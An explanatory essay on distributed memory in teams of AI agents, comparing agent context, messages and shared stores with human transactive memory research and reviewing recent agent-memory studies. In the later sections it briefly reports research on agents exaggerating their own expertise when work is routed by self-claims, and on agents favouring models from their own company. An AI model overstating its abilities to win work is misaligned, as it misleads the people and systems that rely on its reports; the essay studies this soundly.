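# Distributed memory in teams of AI agents, and who answers for what the team believes

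## How a team of AI agents stores what it knows

A team of AI agents is a group of programs, each built on a large language model, that split a task between them, work on the parts separately and combine the results. Businesses use such teams to review contracts, migrate software and search document collections too big for one program to read. The agents also read separately, so what one finds does not reach the others unless something passes it on. Human teams have a similar problem and overcome much of it by keeping track of who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. How far the comparison holds depends on where an agent team keeps its information, who can read it and how long it lasts.

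### Agents, leads and workers

A language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it retains nothing between runs. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with instructions, tools and some form of memory, so that it can act over many steps.

The AI Village, a project in which 27 agents pursue goals together for eight hours a day, shows the loop in a simple form. Kozobarich (2026) followed the project as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. At the start of a session, the model receives a prompt with the agent's identity, tools, current goal, recent chat messages and memory file. The model reasons and takes one action, such as a click or a chat message. Then the loop repeats. After 40 actions, the agent must choose what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarizes it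 and continues with the summary.

A model's context is the text it can process at one time. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are word fragments, and every model has a limit. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) gives the limit as 200,000 tokens for earlier Claude models and a million for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Agents can cooperate as equals or under a leader. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the designs of the time this way. The version with a leader is now a standard product feature. A lead agent assigns subtasks to worker agents and combines their reports. *Multiagent orchestration*, the documentation for Anthropic's hosted agent service, includes a sample lead told to pass code review to one worker and test writing to another. The lead can have up to 25 workers open at a time, and they cannot take on workers of their own.

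A worker starts with little besides its instructions, so their wording matters. In a June 2025 account that the programmer Simon Willison excerpted on his blog, Anthropic's engineers wrote that each worker needs an objective, an output format and guidance on tools and sources. Early versions of their system started 50 workers for simple queries.

In an invented example, a firm asks a team of AI agents, made up of a lead and three workers, whether it should buy another company. Worker 1 reads the company's annual report and finds revenue of $48m. Worker 2 reads a loan file and finds revenue of $41m. Worker 3 writes notes to a shared store. The lead writes the advice using only the reports that the workers send, without opening the documents or the store. Both revenue figures might be right, since the loan file could cover a different twelve months or leave out sales that the lender does not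 count.

### Four places where information can sit

Model weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the agent works. They hold what the model learned from its training text, such as what revenue is and how an annual report differs from a loan file. Agents in a team usually have the same weights. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, workers in the coding tool Claude Code use the lead's model by default. An O'Reilly article describes the typical team as several agents that run on one base model and differ only in their prompts. Some teams use different models. In a sample team for Anthropic's hosted service, the lead runs on Claude Opus 5.5 and the workers run on the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5.

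Three AI workers with the same weights have the same training, unlike a human accountant and a human lawyer working on a deal. The AI workers differ only in their instructions, their tools and what they have read since they started.

That reading sits in each agent's context, along with its instructions and the output of the tools it has used. Worker 1's $48m is there. Documents usually take up most of the room. In a test run that He describes, an agent read eight synthetic review documents on animals used in ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. By the end, the agent had already taken notes on all eight, but file contents still made up 96 percent of its 335,279-token context. An agent may also fail to use information in its context, because models recall details less accurately as the context grows, an effect engineers call context rot.

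Messages copy part of one agent's context into another's. A Claude Code worker normally starts without seeing the lead's conversation or the files the lead has read. It gets a task message, does its work and sends back a final report, while the searches, logs and file contents stay in its own context. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature that gives each agent a mailbox file and lets any worker write to any other by name, but the workers still do not receive the lead's conversation history. In the company case, the lead learns of the $41m only if worker 2 puts it in the report, and experiments show that such handoffs do lose facts.

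A memory store is a set of files or a database, kept outside the model, that agents write to and later read from. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes it as a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as an ordinary folder. Many sessions can share one store, some with permission to write and others only to read. Every change leaves an earlier version behind, so a person can check who changed what and when. Anthropic may delete versions after 30 days, except recent versions of documents still in the store.

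| Place | In the company case | Who can read it | When the session ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | General knowledge of accounts and loans | Every agent on the same model | No change |
| Context | $48m for worker 1, $41m for worker 2 | That agent alone | Gone, unless software saved a transcript |
| Messages | The workers' reports to the lead | Sender and recipient | Gone with both contexts, unless software logged them |
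| Memory store | Worker 3's notes | Any agent with access | Remains until someone edits or deletes it |

### What survives a reset, and what a summary drops

When a session in Anthropic's hosted service ends, its context is lost. Worker 3's notes would still be there the next morning, but worker 1's reading of the annual report would be gone unless worker 1 had written it down.

Claude Code saves a transcript of what each worker did, for 30 days by default, and can restart many workers from it with their full history. But until something reloads the transcript, the $41m can be on disk while no agent in the team has it in its context.

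An agent's context can fill up in the middle of a job. Software can then delete old tool results and keep only a record of each call, which loses little if the agent can fetch the document again. It can also replace the whole conversation with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Or the agent can write notes to a store as it works. The lead agent in Anthropic's 2025 research system, for example, saved its plan at the outset because the software would truncate any context longer than 200,000 tokens.

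To test which details survive compaction, He reran the ageing-research task with compaction set to begin once the context passed 180,000 tokens. The eight documents came to about 329,000 tokens. A summary of roughly 2,783 tokens, under one percent of that length, replaced everything before it. When He searched the summary for six details, it contained three central facts, including the 18-day median lifespan of the worm *C. elegans*, but lacked three figures from appendix tables: a heterogeneity statistic, an effect size and a ratio for liver tissue. The agent finished its review from a context of under 6,000 tokens without going back to the full documents.

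This single run was more a demonstration than a measurement. The details were chosen because three were expected to survive and three were not, and the check was a plain text search that would count any "18" or "60" in the summary as a hit. Still, a summary that short has to leave out nearly everything, and the model writes it without information about which figure someone will need later. Developers can supply their own instructions for the summary, for example to keep every lifespan figure together with its source organism, but this protects only the details they thought of in advance.

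Kozobarich reports a loss that is harder to spot, in which repeated summarizing in the AI Village keeps conclusions but can lose the doubts and reasoning behind them. An agent may then read in its memory file that it checked a document thoroughly, with no record of how thorough the check was. Within a session, agents often catch such problems by going back to their action logs. But after enough summaries only the conclusion is left, and the agent takes it as given in the next session. Worker 2 would have the same problem if its note kept "$41m" but left out the twelve months the figure applies to.

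### Private, partly shared and fully shared memory

Claude Code's workers have private memory by default. Each one has its own context, and only its final report returns to the lead. A developer can also give a worker its own folder that lasts between sessions. Each time the worker starts, Claude Code adds the opening of the folder's main file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, to its instructions. The separation is incomplete because most workers load the same standing project instructions as the lead, and a type called a fork starts with a copy of the lead's entire conversation. In the company purchase, private memory would keep workers 1 and 2 from seeing each other's figures. Only the lead could notice the conflict, and only if both figures appeared in the reports.

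Agents in Anthropic's hosted service share part of their memory. All agents in a session use one filesystem, but each has its own context and conversation history. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a lead agent that runs an investigation while workers go through deployment history, error logs, metrics and support tickets in parallel. Under this design, a worker can make its findings available to the others by saving them to a file, but they enter another agent's context only if that agent reads the file.

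CrewAI, a framework for building agent teams, goes further. With memory turned on, according to CrewAI's *Memory*, all agents in a team share one store unless a developer gives an agent its own. After each task the software extracts separate facts from the output and saves them. Before each task it searches the store and adds what it finds to the agent's prompt, so the agent need not know that a note exists in order to receive it. The search ranks records by a weighted sum:

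score = *a* × similarity + *b* × 0.5^(age ÷ half-life) + *c* × importance

Similarity measures how close a record is in meaning to the query. Age and half-life are in days, and importance is a value from 0 to 1 that the software assigns when it saves the record. For fast-moving projects, CrewAI suggests weights of 0.3 for similarity, 0.5 for recency and 0.2 for importance, with a half-life of seven days. Suppose the store holds both revenue figures, each with a similarity of 0.8 and an importance of 0.5, and the $48m figure is two weeks old while the $41m figure arrived today. The older record scores about 0.47 and the newer one 0.84, but the formula doesn't measure which figure is right.

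The store may not keep both records. When a new record is similar enough to an old one (the default threshold is 0.85), a language model decides whether to keep the old record, update it or delete it as outdated or contradicted, and whether to save the new one separately. Two sentences that differ only in the revenue figure could well pass that threshold. If the model deletes the older record, agents that search the store later will find only one figure and no sign that the sources disagreed.

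Letta's *Shared memory* describes a simpler arrangement, in which a developer attaches one block of text to several agents and each sees any update immediately. This carries a similar risk, because if two agents rewrite the whole block at about the same time, the later version replaces the earlier one. Full sharing addresses the problem of notes going unread, but it also means a false entry can reach every agent in the team.

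### What the team believes about revenue

Suppose the lead recommends the purchase, the firm goes ahead, and the advice turns out to be wrong because revenue was lower than the lead had assumed. It is unclear what the team believed about revenue. Worker 1 had $48m in its context and worker 2 had $41m. Worker 3's notes may contain one figure, both or neither, and the lead had whatever the reports passed on. The figure in the final advice is the obvious candidate for the team's belief, since the firm relied on it, but the team also had evidence against that figure in a context the lead could not read. The team may have had no single belief about revenue.

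It is no easier to say who should answer for the advice. The firm chose to rely on it. Someone set up the team so that the lead would see only reports, and someone else sold the software whose defaults made that the easy choice. A manager may also have approved the purchase without opening the loan file. Each of them could point out that the team had the correct figure the whole time.

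## Transactive memory in human teams

Human colleagues often avoid the mistake in the company case because one of them knows whom to ask. Suppose an accountant reads the annual report, a lawyer reads the loan file, and a partner at the firm writes the advice. The partner has opened neither document but knows that the lawyer has the loan file and that lenders watch revenue. So the partner asks the lawyer for the revenue figure and hears $41m, and the three of them work out why it differs from the accountant's $48m.

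In 1985 the psychologists Daniel Wegner, Toni Giuliano and Paula Hertel called this kind of arrangement transactive memory. They developed the idea for couples, in which one partner may know where the candles are and the other how to get to the airport. Researchers have since looked for it in working groups, including air traffic controllers, anesthesia teams and software developers.

### Separate memories and a directory

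A transactive memory system consists of what each member remembers, a directory of which member knows about which subject, and the exchanges that keep both in use. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, explained the directory by comparing people to computers. Computers with separate memories can share information if each keeps a short record of what the others contain. Other computers read from and write to one common store, which people cannot do because nothing connects their brains. The partner's directory has a short record of this kind for the lawyer, which lists "loan terms" but not the terms themselves.

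The exchanges follow the three stages psychologists use to describe individual memory. In encoding, new information arrives and the group settles, aloud or by habit, who will keep it. For example, if the bank sends the partner an amended loan agreement, the partner forwards it to the lawyer. In storage, the lawyer keeps the details and the others remember only that the lawyer has them. In retrieval, a member who needs the details works out whom to ask and contacts that person. If no name comes to mind, the member can ask a colleague who might know one. Wegner (1995), in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, named the tasks a group must manage for this to work: allocating information to members, coordinating retrieval and updating the directory.

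Many researchers shorten all this to "a shared understanding of who knows what". Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, argue that this definition leaves out too much. Three people who have all read the loan file, and know that they all have, would meet it, but none of them would gain by asking another. Members must also know different things and use the directory to assign new information and retrieve old information. Combining what they retrieve can produce knowledge that no member had before. For example, if the accountant knows that the $48m covers the year to March and the lawyer knows that the $41m covers the year to September, together they can work out that revenue is falling.

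Members of a team may have different directories of who knows what. Most earlier research assumed that they all have the same one, but *The Catalyst Effect*, an article in the *Academy of Management Journal*, compared teams in which one central member knows who knows what with teams in which everyone does.

### How someone becomes responsible for a subject

Strangers use stereotypes based on sex, age and other visible traits to guess what a person knows. Wegner and colleagues call these guesses default settings. People replace the defaults as they get to know each other. Sometimes they agree on who is responsible for a subject, so the partner who takes on the bills becomes the source for anything about the couple's money. They also infer expertise from what they learn about each other, so a partner who likes the zoo becomes the one to ask about animals. Someone who knows nothing about a subject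 will also assume that almost anyone else knows more.

People also tend to defer to whoever heard about something first, spent longest on it or heard about it most recently. In the deal team, the lawyer who took the bank's first call could become the person the others defer to on everything to do with the bank.

None of these routes involves testing what the person knows. The lawyer may have had the loan file for a week without reaching the page on revenue.

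Teams usually build a directory of who knows what by talking. Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues (2021), in *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems*, reviewed 64 studies and concluded that transactive memory systems form when people communicate about their expertise. As a system develops, members talk more about who should take in new information and how to retrieve existing information. But the review also found that members don't have to talk to each other directly, which matters for any team whose members learn about each other from a written description.

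### Groupthink, shared mental models and archives

Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to protect its agreement by suppressing doubts. It concerns pressure on what members say and conclude, whereas transactive memory concerns who knows what. A team can have both, as when the partner knows that the lawyer has read the loan file but discourages the lawyer from raising a problem with it.

A shared mental model is an understanding that team members have in common. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a sales team whose members all have the same minimum figure in mind for success. In its example of transactive memory, one member of the team knows that another has collected the latest profit numbers. It helps a shared mental model if members' knowledge matches, while in transactive memory most of their knowledge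 should differ, apart from the directory of who knows what.

A lawyer on a team can take responsibility for a subject, notice that a new document belongs to it, and point out that a question rests on a misunderstanding. An archive stores information, and an index can show where to find it, but neither can do these things. Archives are often part of a team's working memory, but a team that has only an archive has nobody responsible for knowing a subject.

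### Couples who already had a system

If couples divide up what they remember, a new division imposed on them should disrupt them more than it disrupts strangers. Wegner and colleagues tested this in 1991 with 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. They randomly kept some people with their partners and paired the others with a stranger of the opposite sex from another couple.

Each pair studied 64 sentences, four to a card, with 30 seconds per card and no talking. Every sentence had an underlined word or phrase to remember, from one of seven subjects: science, food, spelling, alcohol, history, television and psychology. One sentence was "Midori is a Japanese melon liqueur." The researchers told some pairs which partner should remember which subjects, and gave other pairs no such instruction. They based each division on an earlier participant's answers about which partner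 knew more about each subject, so it matched the current pair's expertise only by chance.

After five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, the partners separated and each wrote down everything they could recall. The pair's score was the number of items that at least one of them remembered.

| | No subjects assigned | Subjects assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Dating couples | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

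Couples did better than strangers when given no plan, but worse when given one. The paper repeats the strangers' averages with slightly different values, 25.4 and 30.8, but the pattern is the same.

The evidence that assigning subjects to couples did damage is stronger than the evidence that couples left alone had an advantage. The damage was large and statistically clear, while the advantage was small and counts as significant only because the researchers had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test. They called it "not particularly robust".

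People in couples with a plan remembered 13.7 items on average, against 18.9 for people in couples without one. The number of items that both partners remembered fell along with the number that only one did, so the damage did not come from partners learning the same items twice. The plan had not put couples off the whole session either, since they did as well as the others on the jigsaw.

Wegner and colleagues found a clue in how well people recalled the items they had been told to remember in subjects they already considered their own. People with their usual partner recalled 17 percent of these items, and people with a stranger recalled 28 percent. Being told to remember what they normally remembered unprompted seems to have made the usual partners worse at it. This analysis used only 21 pairs, and nobody had predicted the result, so it is tentative.

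The experiment showed that couples had something like a directory. Partners agreed on which of them knew more about 5.5 of the seven subjects, compared with 4.0 for strangers and 3.5 by chance. The experiment did not test retrieval, because partners could not question each other. Adding up their separate lists also cannot show whether they remembered anything as a couple. Barnier, Klein and Harris (2018), in *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups*, say that one of the main unsolved problems with Wegner's theory is how to measure group memory that is more than the sum of its members' memories.

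### Groups that learned to build a radio

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, extended the idea from couples to work groups. They taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and some alone. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and build a radio in a same-gender group of three. People who had trained in a group stayed with the same colleagues, while those who had trained alone joined a newly formed group.

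Liang and colleagues found that the groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios. To learn why, they had raters watch videotapes of the groups and judge whether members specialized in remembering different parts of the assembly, worked together efficiently, and trusted one another's knowledge of radios. The researchers attributed the advantage of joint training mainly to transactive memory.

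Joint training also helps members get to know each other better, and they may like each other more. In a later experiment, Richard Moreland and colleagues gave a team-building exercise to groups whose members had trained separately, and these groups still did worse than groups that had trained together. In 2000, Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky gave members feedback on how skilled each colleague was at the different parts of the task, without letting them talk to each other first. The feedback alone improved performance, which is good evidence that the directory itself helps, whether or not the members know each other well.

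The videotapes are weaker evidence because working together efficiently on the radio, which was one of the signs of transactive memory, is also part of building a radio well. Some link between the signs of transactive memory and how well the radios were built was therefore bound to appear.

### Measuring the system with a questionnaire

The radio-building task is hard to use outside a laboratory. In *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, Lewis (2003) turned the three signs into a 15-item questionnaire and tested it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 consulting teams of MBA students and 27 teams from technology companies. Team members answer on a five-point scale. The items cover specialization (members know different things), credibility (they rely on each other's knowledge) and coordination (their work fits together smoothly). According to a UC San Diego summary of team measures,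 the questionnaire's reliability is above 0.80, which means that answers to related items mostly agree.

Lewis and Herndon, one of whom designed the scale, argue that the three scores are more like symptoms of a transactive memory system than parts of it, though researchers often treat them as parts. The scores point to such a system only when all three appear together. A team with no directory can still be well coordinated because it has a detailed schedule or a strict hierarchy.

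A more basic objection is that the questionnaire measures members' impressions and, as Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues note, does not model how the team's knowledge is actually arranged. If the accountant, the lawyer and the partner all think that they have separate specialties, trust each other and work well together, they would score high even if the partner was wrong about who had read the loan file. A successful team might also rate its coordination highly because it was successful.

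Transactive memory can also be measured more directly than by questionnaire. In a 2003 study of groups at an apparel and sporting goods company, John Austin scored what the groups knew, how specialized the members were, whether they agreed about who knew what, and whether they were right. Groups with higher combined scores performed better in both outside evaluations and their own. Zhou and Pazos (2020) pooled earlier studies in *Empirical perspectives of transactive memory systems* and found that the correlation between transactive memory and team outcomes did not depend on how researchers had measured transactive memory. This is evidence against the idea that the questionnaire measures only good feeling. Questionnaires and direct tests may still measure different things, though, since two different qualities can correlate equally strongly with good results.

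### How much it helps

Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues combined 128 studies of team cognition, covering 4,943 teams. They classed transactive memory as knowledge that members divide between them, and shared mental models as knowledge that members have in common. After correction for measurement error, the correlation with team performance was 0.29 for divided knowledge and 0.39 for knowledge in common. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8 percent of the differences in performance between teams.

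An earlier version of the analysis, from 2010, drew on 65 studies and found that divided knowledge had the stronger link with performance. Nearly doubling the number of studies reversed the order, so neither ranking deserves much confidence. In the newer analysis, divided knowledge was still more closely linked to how well teams worked together, for example in planning and coordinating, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.32.

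Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between divided knowledge and performance ranges from 0.07 to 0.51 across most settings, so transactive memory may make almost no difference in some kinds of team.

Part of the variation is cultural. In *Transactive memory systems in context*, Bachrach, Lewis and colleagues (2019) analyzed 76 studies and found that transactive memory was more strongly linked to performance in countries where people accept unequal power more readily and are more loyal to their groups. They also found that teams with effective leaders and more skilled members had better-developed systems, while teams with more diverse information had weaker ones. The last result is awkward because teams whose members know different things have the most to gain from knowing who knows what.

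How much transactive memory helps probably depends on the task too. Lewis and Herndon expect it to help most when a team can split the work into parts, the members want the same outcome and there is a right answer. They also expect it to help more with carrying out a task than with generating ideas or choosing between options. These are predictions, but they fit the evidence Lewis and Herndon review, in which transactive memory is strongly linked to performance on assembly tasks and less strongly on some others. In the best-known experiment on work groups, the task was building a radio, which has all these features, so the benefit it found may be close to the largest possible. Advising on a purchase involves more judgment, so the benefit could be smaller.

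### How it fails

A team's directory can be wrong even when everyone agrees on it. Brandon and Hollingshead (2004), in *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, distinguish its accuracy (whether members are right about each other's expertise) from its sharedness (whether they see that expertise the same way). Everyone on the deal team might agree that the lawyer knows the loan terms, although it was a trainee who read the file and the lawyer only signed the cover note. Agreement makes this error harder to notice, because nobody has a reason to ask the trainee. Stereotypes can cause such errors from the start. Lewis and Herndon describe an experiment in which people used gender stereotypes to guess what their partners knew, and these guesses affected who took responsibility for what.

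When a member leaves, the team loses what that person knew, and its directory of who knows what still lists them. The habits built around the old member can do more damage than the missing knowledge. In a 2007 laboratory study by Lewis and colleagues, groups that had developed a transactive memory system had one member replaced. They tended to keep the old division of knowledge, and their performance on an assembly task suffered, mainly because of how members assigned and retrieved information and less because of gaps in what they knew. In other groups that also had a member replaced, a coach had the members reflect on what each of them now knew. The problem disappeared, and these groups did better than groups whose membership had stayed the same.

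Some subjects end up with no owner. Wegner and colleagues give the example of a couple in which one person has always remembered directions, until the other starts doing it too. Unless they agree on a clear handover, on some trips each will leave the route to the other and neither will learn it. They won't notice the gap until someone asks for the route, because relying on the other person to remember feels the same as it does when the system works. A larger gap opens after a breakup, when each person suddenly has to handle all the subjects the other used to cover.

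Experts can also withhold what they know, although most research assumes that team members want to share. Sirkka Jarvenpaa and Ann Majchrzak, who studied security professionals, argued that experts with conflicting goals may hold back useful knowledge even when their colleagues know they have it. Yan and colleagues likewise found that a well-developed transactive memory system does not guarantee good information sharing.

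A team can also trust an expert who is wrong. Dividing knowledge makes this more likely, because the team saves effort only if the accountant does not also read the loan file, and an accountant who has not read it cannot catch the lawyer's mistake. Lewis's questionnaire measures trust as a sign of a working system, whether or not the expert deserves it. Members revise the directory when they discover that an expert's answer was false, but in the company case that could be months after the purchase.

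## Whether AI agent teams have transactive memory

Several groups of engineers have borrowed the term transactive memory for systems that help AI agents use each other's knowledge. It is not obvious that the term fits. Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, thought it unclear whether even mixed teams of people and AI could develop transactive memory. The research on people suggests four conditions that a team of agents would have to meet:

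1. Members have different information or skills.
2. A directory records which member has what.
3. Members use the directory, both to decide who should keep new information and to find out whom to ask.
4. Results correct the directory, so that an entry changes when a member turns out to be wrong.

The human deal team meets all four. The partner knows who has read which document, uses that knowledge to send papers and questions to the right person, and would rely less on the lawyer after the lawyer gave a wrong answer. In the AI team, workers 1 and 2 have also read different documents, and the lead has a kind of directory because its context shows which document it gave to whom. But the lead never uses this directory to go back and ask worker 2 about revenue.

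Yan and colleagues found that human teams can manage without talking directly, so a page written by a developer could serve as a team's directory of who knows what. The sample lead agent in Anthropic's documentation already has a two-line directory, which lists one worker for reviewing code and another for writing tests. But those lines stay the same even if the reviewer misses many bugs.

### A pool that every agent can read

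In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) describe a system named after the theory, in which agents share a pool of records. They collected successful attempts at tasks from more than 30 models and let agents look things up in them. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as cleaning an apple and putting it on a side table, and WebArena, a group of imitation websites on which an agent has to carry out instructions.

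For every step of a successful attempt, the software stores the next five steps. It labels them with a list of numbers computed from the task, the previous five steps and what the agent could see then. When another agent is partway through a task, a language model determines whether to look something up. If so, the software computes the same kind of label for that agent's situation, finds the stored sequences with the most similar labels and adds one of them to the agent's prompt.

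The simplest version selects by similarity alone. In other versions, a ranker, a small model trained to predict which piece will help, picks from the 20 most similar pieces. To train it, Kim and colleagues had an agent attempt a task alone, then returned to a random point in the attempt, gave the agent a piece from the pool and let it continue. The change in the agent's score measured how useful the piece was. The ranker uses 44 facts about the piece and the situation, 13 of which describe the agent that produced the piece, mainly its scores on public benchmarks.

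On ALFWorld, agents succeeded at 47 percent of tasks without the pool, 55 percent with the most similar piece and 64 percent with the best ranker. On WebArena, success rose from 18 to 20 percent, and no ranker raised it further. WebArena had only 88 test tasks, so the gain was about two tasks and could easily be due to chance. The pool also cut the cost of each solved task by between 11 and 34 percent for the two models whose costs Kim and colleagues calculated.

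The agents that fill the pool have different experience, and the variety seems to help. Three of them supplied 98.6 percent of the ALFWorld pieces, yet the other 31 supplied about a third of the pieces that agents retrieved. But once a record is in the pool, every agent can read it without consulting the agent that produced it. The index matches a situation to a record, whereas a directory would match it to a team member. This makes the pool closer to a library than to a team with divided expertise. The largest contributor on ALFWorld, a model trained for that game, supplied 78 percent of the pieces but never used the pool itself.

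The benchmark scores could make the ranker look like a directory, and Kim and colleagues describe it as a way of modeling trust in producers. Seven of the ten facts that weighed most in the best ALFWorld ranker were benchmark scores. Oddly, a high score on one science coding test counted in a piece's favor, while a high score on a test of graduate-level science counted against it. How much stronger the producer was than the reader made almost no difference to how much the piece helped. The ranker has learned something about its sources, as a reader may learn which publishers to trust without working with their authors.

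Results determine what enters the pool because the software stores only successes, but Kim and colleagues describe no way to remove a piece that later misleads its readers. They leave the problem of malicious contributors to future work.

### Where the directory's entries come from

A team with a real directory needs someone to write it. In CoThinker, the system presented in *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a manager agent does this. Six agents work on the same problem for three rounds, each with its own style of thinking. After each round, the manager reads all six answers and fills in a form with three parts: a directory of what each agent contributed, the points they agree on and the questions still open. A sample entry records that Agent A, the analytical one, flagged three inconsistencies in the data. Before the next round, every agent gets the form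 and three of the other agents' answers.

On a set of math problems, adding the form raised Qwen3-30B's score from 76.4 to 81.9 but lowered GPT-5 Nano's from 62.4 to 56.0 and GPT-OSS-20B's from 58.4 to 57.2. Shang and colleagues found that the two GPT models often refused to show their intermediate reasoning, which left the manager with little to summarize. Another, simpler reason may be that all six agents had read the same problem, so there was little for a directory to record, and knowing who found the inconsistencies is of little use to an agent that can read about them in the same form. The test added or removed the whole form at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the directory.

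It takes less work to ask each agent what it is good at. In *MetaCogAgent* (2026), an agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 before it starts a subtask, and the software reassigns the subtask if the rating is low. People similarly have metamemory, a sense of what they do and don't know, which *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) describes as expanding to cover what others know. But both people and agents can make wrong claims about what they know. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) points out that if software assigns work according to what agents claim, it rewards exaggeration and sends the most work to the least honest agents.

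There is little evidence so far that agents respond to this incentive. *EAIR* (2026) compared agents' bids for review work with their measured skill. When the agents had to compete, a generalist agent described itself more assertively in 12 of 30 trials and less assertively in 7, a difference that could be chance. *EAIR* still recommends assigning work by independently assessed expertise. This seems right even if no agent exaggerates, because an honest agent can misjudge its own skill.

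Entries can also come from past results. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMA-Mem, a system with three kinds of memory: episodes (what happened on each task), procedures (strategies that worked more than once) and a transactive part. The transactive part includes each agent's specialties, estimated skill at each type of task, history of working with the others and success rate. It also lists which combinations of agents suit which types of task. The system consults these records when it splits up a task and assigns roles, and updates them after each task.

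An agent's success rate is the number of its tasks that succeeded divided by the number it took part in. If the software credits every member with the team's result, five agents that always work together would all have the same rate, regardless of which ones did the good work.

Wu and colleagues tested LLMA-Mem with four models on coding, research and database tasks, 100 of each. They scored both the result and the agents' communication on a scale of 0 to 100. The average over the whole run was higher with LLMA-Mem than without memory in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task type, by 0.3 to 5.9 points. It isn't clear that the profiles contributed to this, because they never ran the system without profiles, and the prompts they published insert episodes and procedures into an agent's context but no profiles.

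Some knowledge of who does what appeared elsewhere, in the only stored procedure that Wu and colleagues print. It comes from the private memory of agent 2 in a coding team. The procedure has agent 1 create a first version of the program immediately, then has agent 2 check the requirements with agent 1 before adding missing functions. The agents had worked out this division of labor and saved it for reuse. The procedure had succeeded 24 times and failed 22 times.

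### Whether agents consult a directory

People who know which teammate has the right expertise still have to ask that teammate for help. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents do this. They let each of 11 models from seven companies hand part of its task to any of the others. Software had compiled a card for each model, listing its pass rates on up to seven skills in earlier tasks. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, listed 82 percent for following a company's policies and 55 percent for handling long inputs. They then counted how often a handover went to the model with the best record on the skill that the work seemed to need.

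| What the agent had | Handovers that went to the best model |
|---|---|
| Only the other models' names | 14.2% |
| Cards of pass rates that it could open | 29.5% |
| The same cards, with a description also in its instructions | 20.8% |
| Cards written by two AI judges, also in its instructions | 15.5% |
| Cards based on vendors' claims and public leaderboards, also in its instructions | 7.5% |

A directory of measured results doubled the share of good choices if the agent opened it only when needed. A directory based on vendors' claims and leaderboards did worse than no directory, which is another reason not to fill one with claims by members or their makers. Agents also favored models from their own company, choosing them 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as expected by chance.

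Choosing colleagues better did not improve the agents' work, which was of about the same quality whatever information they had been given. One likely reason is that they seldom asked for help. With only names to go on, they made between 0.02 and 0.41 handovers per task, depending on the test, so a better choice of colleague could make little difference. Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation would add 15 to 31 percentage points, but they calculated this on the most optimistic assumptions.

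Using a directory also means deciding who should keep new information, and the agent systems hardly do this. Kim and colleagues' software puts every success into the same pool. CoThinker's manager gives every agent the same form, and even the answers an agent sees are chosen without the directory, by how similar they are to its own, with a few picked at random. LLMA-Mem comes nearest, because an agent that gets a task because of its profile can keep its own memory of that task.

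### Learning from wrong answers

*Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) concentrates on correcting the directory. A central model receives answers from three small models, one chosen for mathematics, one for answering questions from documents and one for code. It has to decide which answer to trust, often without being able to check any of them, so Σ-Mem gives it a record of how reliable each small model has been on each kind of question.

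The software first turns a question into a list of numbers, so that it can measure how similar two questions are. After the central model has chosen, an outside source marks each answer as right (+1) or wrong (−1). Leaving out a constant, a model's reliability on a new question is a sum over all the earlier ones:

reliability = sum of (result × similarity² × *g*^age)

Here *g* is a number below 1 that makes old results count for less, and age is the number of questions since each result. Suppose a model was right on two questions that have a similarity of 0.9 to the new one, and wrong on a third with a similarity of 0.3. If we ignore age, its reliability is 0.81 + 0.81 − 0.09 = 1.53. The wrong answer counts for little because its question was much less similar to the new one. A second record tracks which models tend to be right or wrong together, to help tell real agreement from a shared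 mistake.

The record was most useful when the reliable model changed. The smallest central model tended to rely on one particular model, choosing it about two times in three. On a test where most of the evidence favored a different model, it was right 46 percent of the time without the record and 71 percent with it. When the history was evenly split, four of the five central models did worse with the record than without it. Feng and colleagues say that the memory accurately reflected ambiguous evidence. That is fair, but a team can't tell in advance whether its history is ambiguous.

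On subjects outside its training, the software could pick a model from the record alone, before any model had answered. This gave about 60.7 percent accuracy, compared with 57.5 percent for always using the best single model and 59.1 percent for a majority vote. Even knowing in advance which model was best on each test would have given only 60.8 percent.

All this depends on someone marking the answers, and accuracy fell when Feng and colleagues marked fewer of them. Benchmarks come with an answer key, which the firm in the company case doesn't have while the agents are working.

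Agents are poor at learning which teammate is more reliable, even when every answer is marked right or wrong. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent pass arithmetic questions to one of two others, which were right 60 and 50 percent of the time. The agent saw the full record of results before each of 50 choices. Agents committed to one teammate within the first few rounds, rather than trying both for a while first, and in many of the 30 runs they stayed with the worse one. GPT-5, the newest model tested, did this too, though later models may do better.

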